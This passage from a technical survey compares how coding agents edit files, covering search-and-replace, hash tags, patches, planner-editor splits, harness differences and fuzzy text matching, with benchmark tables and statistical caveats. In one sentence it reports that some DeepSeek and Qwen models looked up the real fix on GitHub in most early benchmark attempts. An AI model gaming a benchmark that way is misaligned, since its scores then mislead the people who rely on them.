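| Gemini 3 Flash | 95%, 70% | 80%, 85% | 95%, 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90%, 85% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65%, 50% | 75%, 70% | 45%, 55% |

Each percentage covers only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five points. Overall, the models solved 143 of 180 tasks with search-and-replace and 136 with hash tags. That lead comes entirely from Python, where they solved 50 with search-and-replace and 41 with hash tags. In the other two languages combined, they solved 93 with search-and-replace and 95 with hash tags. nwyin suggests that Python's significant whitespace makes line-based edits riskier. That is plausible, but a nine-task gap in one language out of three could easily be luck.

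The two tests differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Original test | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Code | JavaScript, from React | Python, TypeScript and Rust |
| Models | 16 | 3 |
| Attempts per model and format | 540 | 60 |
| Compared with hash tags | Patch and search-and-replace | Search-and-replace |
| Feedback from code-checking tools | Yes, according to nwyin | No |

The feedback would come from a language server, a program that checks code as it changes and reports problems such as type errors. nwyin argues that this feedback probably distorts the comparison. Both formats would have received it in the original test, but one may have needed it more. The harness usually rejects a search-and-replace edit that quotes the wrong text, even without a language server, but it accepts an edit that cites a valid tag on the wrong line. A language server might then catch the resulting error.

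The replication weakens the case for hash tags as a general improvement on search-and-replace. Its comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because the hash-tag scores come from earlier runs than the others. It doesn't contradict the result for Grok Code Fast 1, since it included neither that model nor the patch format.

Both tests include a description of what is wrong and require only a tiny repair, so writing the edit is a large part of the work. In an ordinary task, the agent must also find the cause and decide how to fix it, so I expect the format to affect the success rate less.

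### Editing functions by name

*CODESTRUCT* tests a different way of specifying where an edit goes. It uses SWE-bench Verified, where agents do have to find the cause. Its harness parses each file into a syntax tree, the nested structure of classes, functions and statements. The model can then replace a function or method, remove it or insert code after it by giving its name, such as `users.py::process_all`. The harness restores the indentation and rejects any edit that would leave a syntax error. Cheng and colleagues' FuncDiff also replaces whole functions, but finds them by their quoted text.

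Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, gave this editing tool and a matching reading tool to SWE-agent, a research agent that normally edits by search-and-replace. These are the resolve rates and the average number of failed edits per task:

| Model | Resolve rate, text tools | Resolve rate, CodeStruct | Failed edits, text tools | Failed edits, CodeStruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
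| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 13.01 | 10.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | 14.25 | 11.97 |

GPT-5 made 374 fewer failed edits over the 500 tasks but solved only six more of them, evidently because it had already been recovering from nearly all its failed edits. Its cost fell by 19.5%, and its output tokens fell by almost half.

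Even those six tasks may be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. Only GPT-5-nano's gain is clearly larger than that variation.

With the text tools, GPT-5-nano finished 233 of the 500 tasks without producing any change. With CodeStruct, that number fell to 36 and the model solved 104 more tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-nano often had the right fix but couldn't write it as a search-and-replace edit, and that the new reading tool helped it find the right code and keep going. The second explanation fits the data better, because GPT-5-nano's edits failed more often with CodeStruct.

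To separate the two tools' effects, Kim and colleagues removed each in turn for two of the other models. Without the editing tool, the resolve rate fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.2 for Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5-mini's cost rose by 38.7%. Without the reading tool, the resolve rates fell by 5.2 and 7.8 points, leaving both models below their original scores with text tools. This may be because the remaining tools no longer worked well together, so the larger drops may overstate the reading tool's value.

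### Same notation, different packaging

A format's failure rate can also change while the notation stays the same. OpenAI introduced a built-in `apply_patch` tool with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Developers had previously described such a tool to the model themselves. With the built-in version, OpenAI's interface supplies the description, and the model writes the patch as free text instead of JSON. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that the built-in tool reduced `apply_patch` failures by 35%.

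The comparison was apparently between two ways of offering the same patch format, so it can't show that patches are better than any other format. The guide also gives no sample size or starting rate, so a 35% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 13%, or from 1% to 0.65%. It doesn't report whether GPT-5.1 completed more tasks as a result.

Free text helped a 2025 model, which is consistent with Aider's earlier finding that JSON made edits worse. JSON still causes trouble for newer models. Pi's editing tool accepts a JSON list of replacements, each with one field for the old text and one for the new. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these edits, although the old and new text was correct in every case Ronacher inspected.

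Older Claude models didn't make this mistake. Opus 4.8 made it about 20% of the time in one user's session, but never in response to a fresh request to edit a file. The errors stopped when Ronacher turned on strict mode, which prevents the model from writing fields that the tool doesn't define.

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler structure, and the program quietly discards unknown fields, so a model could invent fields in training without penalty. Anthropic hasn't published the details that would confirm this. If the hypothesis is right, a model can get better at programming while getting worse at editing in other companies' harnesses.

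Heule and Katz, developers of the code editor Cursor, describe the same sensitivity to training in *Continually improving our agent harness*. They say that OpenAI trains its models on patches and Anthropic on string replacement. Either kind of model can use either format, but it makes more mistakes and uses more reasoning tokens with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. Heule and Katz don't publish the size of the effect.

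### What a leaderboard can show

This practice makes leaderboards poor evidence about formats. If a GPT model using patches scores three points higher than a Claude model using search-and-replace, the gap could come from the models' programming ability, their training on each format, or some other part of the harness. Retries also hide many formatting errors.

The edit format can change between benchmarks even for the same family of models. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has a patch tool that GPT models prefer and a search-and-replace tool that Claude and Qwen models prefer. But on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its GPT configurations have only a tool for running shell commands.

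A high score limits how much the edit format could be lowering a model's success rate. If a model solves 90% of tasks with patches, another format could help it solve at most the other 10%. The score doesn't show how the model would have done with a different one.

*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a leaderboard that runs every model in the same minimal agent with only a command line. This makes the comparison between models fairer, although a model with little training in editing through the shell may still be at a disadvantage. The results can't be used to compare edit formats because every model edits the same way.

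Comparing one model's scores in two harnesses looks more useful, and the gaps can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). But harnesses also differ in their instructions, search tools and methods of shortening long conversations, so neither gap can be attributed to the edit format alone.

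### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han published the most careful of the recent comparisons in October 2026. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. They also blocked internet access, because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix on GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

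Of the three harnesses, only mini-SWE-agent has no editing tool, so it relies on shell commands instead. On the 445 less difficult tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 in Claude Code's. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%.

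The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The gap seems to have had nothing to do with editing. Many of the OpenCode runs ended when the model reached the length limit for a single response. Unlike Claude Code, OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when this happened.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three other models in Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Across 642 tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Token use varied much more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

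Given these results, the edit format probably doesn't have a large effect on the success rate of current models in well-made harnesses. A small effect is still possible, because a better editing tool might have made up for a weakness elsewhere in the same harness.

Two experiments changed the tools inside a single harness. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their own harness and gave four models either a set of file tools, including search-and-replace and whole-file writing, or the command line alone. The file tools helped models that were weak at shell commands. Models that were good at shell commands did about as well without the file tools, at a much lower cost. The file tools also had other advantages, such as an automatic check of the code after each edit, so the benefit to the weaker models may not have come from the edit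 format.

In a small but more direct experiment, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, so Claude Opus 5 had to edit through the shell. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 35 or 36 with the unmodified setup, and its result without the editing tools stayed within one task of that. Removing the shell and keeping the editing tools made just as little difference. However, a sample this small could miss a real effect. They calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 445 tasks.

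## Does separating the planner from the editor reduce errors?

Separating the planner from the editor reduces rejected edits if the editor model is good at writing edits. The split has a much smaller effect on how many tasks an agent completes, and in a 2026 retest it lowered the scores of six of seven models. It also allows a new mistake, in which the editor misreads the plan and writes a valid edit that makes the wrong change.

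### Why use two models?

One reason to separate the planner from the editor is that deciding on a change and writing it in a strict format are different skills. For example, Pi rejected correct edits because Claude had added invented fields. The other reason is that an agent may open a dozen files before it finds a bug, and their contents remain in the model's context when it has to copy a few lines exactly. A separate editor starts with only one file and an instruction.

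Aider introduced the split in September 2024 as "architect mode". A strong reasoning model, the architect, describes the solution and may include code, and an editor model turns the description into edits. The aim was to use reasoning models that understood code well but wrote edits the harness often couldn't parse. Aider reported a new record on its own editing benchmark with OpenAI's o1-preview as architect and a DeepSeek model as editor, according to *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025). The record doesn't show how much the split contributed, because o1-preview was already a strong model.

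Hanmongkolchai tested a similar arrangement to get better work from models trained on openly licensed code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added instructions to a file as comments, and a smaller model carried them out. The test used 105 Python editing problems, with 20 attempts at each. When the task descriptions were detailed, Microsoft's Phi-4 alone succeeded in 54.7% of attempts, Gemini alone in 57.7%, and the pair in 68.7%. The pair also made fewer unnecessary changes than either model alone, judging by how many changed lines the tests never ran.

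The pair beat both of its members, which is decent evidence that planning and editing are different skills. But Gemini alone solved 94.3% of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, while the pair solved only 72.4%. All 20 of the pair's attempts at a problem used the same annotated file, so a bad plan probably spoiled every attempt.

### SWE-Edit's viewer and editor

Zhang and colleagues point out that architect mode leaves everything the architect has read in its context. Their system, SWE-Edit, published in April 2026, uses three models to avoid this. The main agent decides what to do. To read a file, it sends a question such as "Where is user authentication handled?" to a viewer, which picks out the relevant lines. To change a file, it sends an instruction to an editor.

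In the main experiment, GPT-5 was the main agent and the cheaper GPT-5-mini filled the other two roles. The baseline was GPT-5 alone with Anthropic's search-and-replace tool. Zhang and colleagues ran each setup three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Setup | Resolve rate | Edit success | Edit calls per task | File views per task | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | 93.4% | 2.86 | 5.78 | $244 |
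| Viewer only | 70.3% | 94.3% | 2.75 | 4.26 | $225 |
| Editor only | 71.3% | 96.1% | 2.33 | 7.78 | $268 |
| Viewer and editor | 72.0% | 96.9% | 2.37 | 7.49 | $200 |

Edit success here means that the edit applied without a formatting error, even if it made the wrong change.

The full system solved about ten more tasks than the baseline and cost 17.9% less. It solved exactly 360 tasks in each of its three runs, which must be partly luck, but the baseline's results also varied little between runs. So the gain, though small, is probably real, at least for GPT-5.

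Adding only the editor raised the cost by 10.1%, though costs varied considerably between runs, so the exact increase is uncertain. GPT-5 looked at files about a third more often when it had to describe its edits in words, perhaps because writing a clear instruction requires understanding the code better. With the viewer, these extra looks cost much less because GPT-5-mini read the files and passed on only the relevant parts. The saving therefore depends on using both the editor and the viewer.

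### How many runs avoid a failed edit?

The reported averages allow a rough estimate of how often a whole run goes by without a failed edit. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that edits fail independently and that every run makes the average number of edit calls. If each edit succeeds with probability s and a run has n edit calls, the chance of no failures is s^n:

- Baseline: 0.934^2.86 ≈ 0.82
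- Viewer and editor: 0.969^2.37 ≈ 0.93

On these assumptions, the share of runs with at least one failed edit falls from about 18% to 7%. Most of the improvement comes from the higher success rate. If the number of calls had stayed at 2.86, the share would still have fallen to about 9%.

The true share of runs with a failed edit is probably lower than estimated in both cases, because failures tend to cluster in the same runs. The baseline averaged 2.86 × 0.066 ≈ 0.19 failed edits per run, so at most 19% of runs can have had one, and the estimate is already close to that limit. If failures always came in pairs, only about 9% of baseline runs would have had any.

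Independence doesn't matter for the total number of failures. Separating the planner from the editor reduced that total from about 94 to about 37 per 500 tasks, while the number of solved tasks rose by about ten. Some of those ten may be unrelated to formatting, since the separation also changed how much code GPT-5 read before it decided on a fix.

### How much depends on the editor

Zhang and colleagues also kept GPT-5-mini as viewer and editor and replaced GPT-5 with three other main models. They ran the first 100 tasks of the benchmark twice:

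| Main model | Edit success, alone | Edit success, split | Resolve rate, alone | Resolve rate, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% | 93.9% | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% | 95.9% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

These models wrote worse edits than GPT-5 on their own, so they had more to gain from the split. With it, all of them reached about the same edit success, as expected when the same model writes every edit.

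The split again had a much smaller effect on how many tasks the models solved. If Kimi K2 made as many edit calls as GPT-5, then by the same arithmetic 45% of its runs would have no failed edit before the split and 86% would have none after it. Yet it solved only about three more tasks in 100. A gain of this size could be chance for any one model, but all three models improved, which is somewhat reassuring.

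Changing the editor while keeping GPT-5 as the main agent shows the dependence more directly. Every row but the first also has a viewer:

| Who writes the edits | Edit success | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 itself (baseline) | 93.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 81.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.9% | 72.0% |
| A separate GPT-5 | 97.5% | 72.4% |

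With a weak editor, separating the planner from the editor produced more failed edits than keeping them together. But an editor that failed nearly a third of the time lowered the resolve rate by only 1.4 points, because GPT-5 could request the edit again.

In the last row, the same model writes the edits with and without the split, so a stronger editor can't explain the rise in its success rate from 93.4% to 97.5%. The clean context may explain it, but the editor also had an easier format. It wrote plain-text search-and-replace blocks and could rewrite the whole file, while the baseline had to fill in the fields of Anthropic's tool.

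The trained editor is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues took 2,800 changes from GitHub pull requests and had GPT-4.1 write an instruction for each. The small model wrote eight candidate edits per instruction, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that matched the real change, apart from comments and whitespace. The model could use search-and-replace or rewrite the file, and unlike AdaEdit, the training did not favour the shorter option.

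On 500 further changes, GPT-4.1 judged 56.0% of the model's edits correct before training and 68.4% after. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that a small model can learn to choose formats, but a version restricted to search-and-replace reached 67.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from practice at editing, and very little from choosing the format.

### A retest on newer models

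*ChainSWE* gives a less favourable picture. Several of its researchers also worked on SWE-Edit, and they tested the same system in July 2026 with seven mostly newer main models. The benchmark has 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in chains of about three related bugs. These are the results when every bug started from correct code, with the average cost of a chain:

| Main model | Solved, no split | Solved, split | Cost, no split | Cost, split |
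|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% | 62.5% | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8% | 36.2% | $1.10 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 64.8% | 37.8% | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5% | 63.5% | $1.80 | $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 62.5% | $1.50 | $5.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.8% | 48.4% | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 61.5% | $1.30 | $1.90 |

The differences for Claude and Gemini are small enough to be chance, but the drops of more than 25 points for the two small GPT models are too large for that. A poor editor is an unlikely cause, because even the untrained Qwen3-8B hurt GPT-5's results only slightly. Perhaps small models are bad at delegating. They may ask the viewer the wrong questions, write vague instructions, or fail to notice when an edit has gone wrong.

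The split also did worse when agents had to build on their own earlier fixes. On average, the models solved the third bug in a chain 27.7% of the time without the split and 17.5% with it. *ChainSWE* suggests that information gets lost between the models.

The choice of tasks may have favoured the unsplit agent. To exclude chains that were too hard, the researchers ran that agent with another model, Qwen3.7-Max, and kept only the chains in which it solved more than half the bugs. Each attempt also had a 30-minute limit, which could hurt a system that makes more model calls. Neither seems likely to explain a 25-point drop. The split also cost more for five of the seven models.

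### SAFEdit and the effect of running tests

A third model call can check the edit. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 as planner, editor and verifier. The planner writes a structured plan, without code, that lists where to edit, what to change and what must stay the same. The editor is instructed to apply the plan literally. The verifier then runs the task's tests. If any fail, a program condenses the output into a short report with the expected and actual values and a suggested repair, and the editor tries again, for up to three rounds.

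The test used 445 tasks from EditBench, a collection of real editing requests from developers, with instructions in five human languages. SAFEdit completed 68.6% of them. A single GPT-4.1 agent with the same test runner and limit completed 60.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best published score for a model working alone, at 64.8%.

The comparison with Claude isn't a fair test of separating the planner from the editor. Claude had one attempt and saw no test results, while SAFEdit passed 51.2% of tasks on its first attempt and gained another 17.4 percentage points from retries. SAFEdit's verifier also ran the same tests that decided success, and its reports could give the editor the expected answers, whereas agents on SWE-bench don't see the tests used to score them.

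The single GPT-4.1 agent is a better comparison because it could run the tests too. The 8.6-point gap could come from the plan, the separate editor or the clearer failure reports, and Tarshish and colleagues did not remove these one at a time. Extra computation may also have helped, though probably not much, since they estimate that the main computation SAFEdit adds over the single agent is one call to the planner.

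Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, provide a way to tell a good plan from an extra call. They had one model write a plan in words and another write a program from it, and they tried many pairs. These are the percentages of 175 programming problems solved by three of the strongest models:

| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
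|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

The DeepSeek models did worse with their own plans and much better with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both setups require an extra call to write the plan, so the quality of the plan mattered more than the extra computation. Both DeepSeek models also wrote better programs from GPT-5.6 Sol's plans than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which again suggests that planning and coding are partly separate skills. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised both DeepSeek models from about 36% to 40%.

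The results may not apply to coding agents. The models wrote new programs instead of editing existing ones, and Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, which probably made a written plan more useful than usual.

### When the editor misreads the plan

Separating the planner from the editor adds a point where meaning can get lost. In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied three systems that pass a written plan from one agent to another. They took problems that the systems had solved, reworded them without changing their meaning, and collected the cases where all ten new attempts failed. In 113 of the 150 failures they examined, the plan was logically sound but the code didn't implement it correctly. The plan was wrong in 23.

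One problem asked for a function that removes every number occurring more than once in a list. The plan told the coder to "remove all duplicates", and the coder kept one copy of each. In about a third of the 113 cases, the coder misunderstood a central concept like this. Others involved neglected edge cases, missing branches, complicated steps, or phrases such as "at least as much as".

A plan that says "remove all duplicates" may not be sound, since it leaves out the one detail that matters. The 75% figure is a share of failures, not of all handovers, and it comes from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o writing new functions. But the planner and the coder in each system were the same model, so the misunderstandings did not come from pairing a strong model with a weak one.

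Separating the planner from the editor can turn an edit that would have been rejected into a silent error. Suppose `users.py` calls `process_user` twice, and the main agent tells the editor to "pass False as the second argument to process_user" without saying which call it means. The editor may change both calls, and both edits will apply without an error. If the main agent had written an equally vague search-and-replace edit itself, the harness would have rejected it because the search text matched both calls.

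A well-formed edit can still be wrong. On the 500 test changes from GitHub, GPT-5-mini's edits had a valid format 96.1% of the time, but GPT-4.1 judged only 77.5% equivalent to the real change. For GPT-5, the figures were 98.1% and 77.2%. Since a much stronger editor did not improve correctness, many of the remaining errors may have come from unclear instructions or mistaken grading.

The viewer creates a similar risk when it passes code to the main agent, because it can leave out relevant lines. In a test on 50 of these changes, it returned 93.8% of the lines that the real change touched, so the main agent would sometimes plan an edit without seeing all the code it affects. The main agent can query the viewer again, but only if it detects that something is missing.

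Several systems include steps to catch errors in the handover from planner to editor. SWE-Edit shows the main agent the changed part of the file after each edit. Lyu and colleagues added a monitor that explains the plan's terms and edge cases to the coder, then checks the code against the plan. Combined with trying several wordings of the task, the monitor fixed 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures, depending on the system and benchmark.

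SAFEdit's retries can fix the editor's mistakes but are less suited to fixing the planner's, because the editor receives the failure report along with the original plan. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can instead call its planner again for a revised plan when a test failure reveals a deeper problem.

*Harness Handbook* (2026) describes a planner that writes the exact old and new text, which leaves the second model little to misread. The planner also declares which parts of the code it intends to change, so the harness can compare the final diff with that declaration. But the planner must again copy code exactly, a task that architect mode gave to a separate editor.

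## Which editing errors are caught, and which damage code silently?

A harness can detect whether an edit fits the file, but not whether the new text is right. Mistakes in edits that quote the old code therefore often produce an error message, and the model can try again. Whole-file rewrites and edits that rely on line numbers alone can damage code without producing an error.

### Who learns of an error?

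The model learns of a rejected edit at once, but a silent error may come to light only in a syntax check, a failing test or the reviewer's diff. The possible errors depend on the format:

| Format | The harness can reject | Silent errors | What could reveal them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | An answer that the length limit cut off | Miscopied lines, dropped functions, placeholders, a missing end of the file, an old copy over newer changes | The diff and tests; for newer changes, a check that the file hasn't changed since the model read it |
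| Search-and-replace, exact and unique | Old text that is missing or occurs twice | Mistakes in the new text | The diff and tests |
| Search-and-replace, fuzzy or first match | Old text unlike anything in the file | Mistakes in the new text, edits in the wrong place | The diff and tests; showing the model the changed lines |
| Unified diff, located by content | Context or removed lines that don't match | Mistakes in the added lines | The diff and tests |
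| Any edit located by line number alone | Numbers beyond the end of the file | Edits in the wrong place | Showing the model the changed lines |
| Function replaced by name | A name that doesn't exist | Edits to another function with the same name, placeholders in the new code | The diff and tests |
| Shell command | A command that fails | Changes to the wrong text, or no change at all | Printing the file afterwards |

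A planner-and-editor split adds misread plans to whatever errors the editor's format allows.

The diff is the most complete check, but it helps only if the reviewer notices the bad lines. Automatic checks run sooner but cover less. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenCode adds a language server's findings to the result of each edit. Aider checks Python files for syntax, compilation and style errors, and by default asks the model for up to three rounds of corrections. Such checks would catch a file that breaks off mid-function, but they could easily miss a function that the model left out completely if nothing else in the file calls it.

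A shell command can also fail without reporting an error. Suppose an agent runs `sed -i '5s/(user)/(user, False)/' users.py` after inserting a line near the top of the file. Line 5 now holds the `print` call, which doesn't contain `(user)`, so the command changes nothing and still exits normally.

Truncation is most dangerous in a whole-file rewrite, because the file loses everything after the point where the model ran out of output tokens. A truncated search-and-replace block lacks its closing marker, so it is easy to detect. A truncated JSON edit is riskier if the harness repairs incomplete answers, because the repaired edit can look valid with part of its text missing. Pi repairs JSON as the answer arrives, so it does not run any tool call from an answer that reached the length limit.

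An edit with several parts can fail halfway and leave only some of the changes in the file. Hermes prevents this by checking that every part fits before it applies any.

The edit format with the fewest errors may still have the most silent ones. In the *AiXapply* experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 had one attempt to merge each snippet of new code into a file. It produced the right result 56.0% of the time with unified diffs, 74.9% with search-and-replace and 91.6% with whole files. But an agent could retry a diff or search-and-replace edit that was rejected, while a wrong whole file can be saved without triggering an error.

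The researchers had also removed cases in which whole-file output failed in at least five of six attempts by three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. This filter favours whole files, but it removed only 2.4% of cases, too few to explain a gap of almost 17 points.

### How a harness matches quoted text

Strict matching accepts only an exact, unique match. Fuzzy matching tries looser comparisons when the exact text is missing. The editing tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* goes through nine methods in order and stops at the first that finds a match:

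1. Look for the exact text.
2. Ignore spaces at the ends of lines.
3. Match the first and last lines, then compare the lines between them. If several places qualify, the similarity must reach 0.3.
4. Treat any run of whitespace as a single space.
5. Ignore indentation and blank lines.
6. Convert written-out codes such as `\n` into the characters they stand for.
7. Trim the ends of the quoted text and extend a partial match to whole lines.
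8. Match the first and last non-empty lines and score every candidate, with a minimum similarity of 0.5.
9. Compare the text line by line at every possible position, ignoring spaces at the ends.

The harness then replaces the passage it found in the file, even where that passage differs from the model's quotation.

Suppose the model wants to edit `users.py` and miscopies the full stop in the middle line:

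```python
        if not check_active(user):
            print("Warning!")
            process_user(user)
```

The first two methods fail, but the third can succeed because the first and last lines match. If the model has repeated "Warning!" in its new text, this fuzzy match changes the message without reporting an error. A strict harness would have rejected the edit and exposed the mistake.

The same first and last lines also enclose lines 3 to 9 of the file, because `process_user(user)` occurs twice. A matcher that relies only on those two lines could replace seven lines instead of three. OpenCode guards against such disproportionate matches.

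Barbaste and colleagues found large differences in how much mismatch harnesses accept:

| Harness | What it tries after the exact text | Similarity threshold | If nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Mistral Vibe | Nothing | None | Returns an error |
| Pi | The same text with standardised whitespace and characters, such as curly quotes | None | Returns an error with advice on unique anchors |
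| OpenCode | Eight looser methods | 0.65 | Returns different errors for missing and ambiguous text |
| Hermes | Eight looser methods | 0.50 to 0.80, depending on the method | Suggests the closest lines |
| Gemini CLI | Flexible whitespace, then a search pattern, then approximate matching | Not given | Asks a language model to repair the edit |
| Aider | Approximate matching | 0.95, on a different scale | Suggests similar lines |

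OpenCode uses Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The usual formula divides that number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. `process_user(user, False)` and `process_user(user, True)` differ by four changes in 25 characters, so their similarity is 0.84. The two calls pass opposite values, but their similarity is well above OpenCode's threshold.

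Aider's match threshold of 0.95 is lenient, because in the matching library it uses, 0 requires a perfect match and 1 accepts almost anything. Aider also has a more targeted method for wrong indentation, which rewrites each line's indentation as a change from the line before. A block then still matches if the model has shifted all of it left or right.

Pi ignores small differences in whitespace and characters when it looks for the quoted text, but limits the damage by keeping the file's original characters on every line that the edit doesn't change.

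### What fuzzy matching gains and costs

*Look Before You Leap* measures both sides of this trade-off with 640 edits to 224 Python files. A program created the correct result first and then wrote each edit in several formats. It also simulated changes to the file after the agent had read it, such as new indentation or extra lines above the edit. These are the results after such changes:

| How the harness finds the place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly without an error |
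|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring whitespace differences | 57.1% | 0% |
| Fuzzy match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, with GNU patch | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 99.1% |

The harness rejected the remaining edits. Every method in the table worked perfectly when the file hadn't changed.

For every 1,000 edits to changed files, exact matching would reject 824, while fuzzy matching would silently misapply 23. On these figures, fuzzy matching is the better choice only if a silent error is less than about 36 times as harmful as a rejection. A rejection often requires one more model call, whereas a silent error can take hours to debug. I therefore think strict matching is the safer default.

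Fuzzy matching did much worse on edits with several parts, where each part had less quoted text to identify where it belonged. It rejected none of these edits and silently misapplied 39.3% of them.

The zeros in the table depend on the harness rejecting search text that matches more than one place. When it instead took the first match, exact search-and-replace silently edited the wrong place 2.0% of the time. The new text was always correct, so the experiment tested only whether edits landed in the right place. It can't show how often a model's search-and-replace edits contain other silent mistakes.

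GNU patch silently misapplied 14% of diffs in Davineni's test but none in *Look Before You Leap*, possibly because the diffs were produced differently. Those in *Look Before You Leap* started with correct positions and context. Sonnet 5 wrote Davineni's diffs, usually with wrong line numbers. Configuration files often repeat the same lines, so a wrong number could make the tool edit another passage that also matched.

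More cautious fuzzy matching may avoid most of the damage. *Look Before You Leap* also tests a method that requires a minimum amount of quoted text and rejects ambiguous matches. This method made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it rejected more edits.

### Do models still need fuzzy matching?

In 2023, Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reported nine times as many editing errors when the developers turned off flexible patching. Many of GPT-4 Turbo's diffs then failed to apply. The model left out comments and blank lines, omitted the plus sign on new lines, removed indentation from whole blocks, and jumped to another part of the file without starting a new hunk.

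To handle these problems, Aider's flexible patching could compare a hunk with the original file to find unmarked new lines, split a large hunk into smaller ones, or use fewer context lines. Aider also prompted the model to replace whole blocks of code instead of scattered lines, and editing errors rose by 30–50% without that instruction.

In 2026, nwyin logged 114 successful and 20 failed search-and-replace edits by GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. The harness could match text fuzzily by ignoring trailing spaces, then indentation, then differences between similar Unicode characters, but no successful edit needed this. About 11 of the failed edits quoted code that didn't exist, and about eight included line numbers in the quoted code. Only one had a whitespace error that fuzzy matching might have fixed. The harness could have removed the line numbers before looking for a match.

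The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Aider's method repaired many kinds of broken diff, while nwyin's handled only whitespace and character differences in search-and-replace edits. Newer models also copy code better. nwyin's sample is small, and finding zero cases in 134 edits is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

Edits still fail, as Kimi K2's results without a separate editor showed. But Zhang and colleagues published no breakdown of the causes, so it isn't clear how many of those failures fuzzy matching could have prevented.

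Mistral Vibe's old tool used approximate matching, with a 90% similarity threshold, only in error messages, so its move to exact matching doesn't settle the question. Vibe's whole-file tool also changed in the same period, which may matter more for silent errors. It can now only create new files, so the model can't use it to overwrite an existing file with a bad copy.

### Placeholders instead of code

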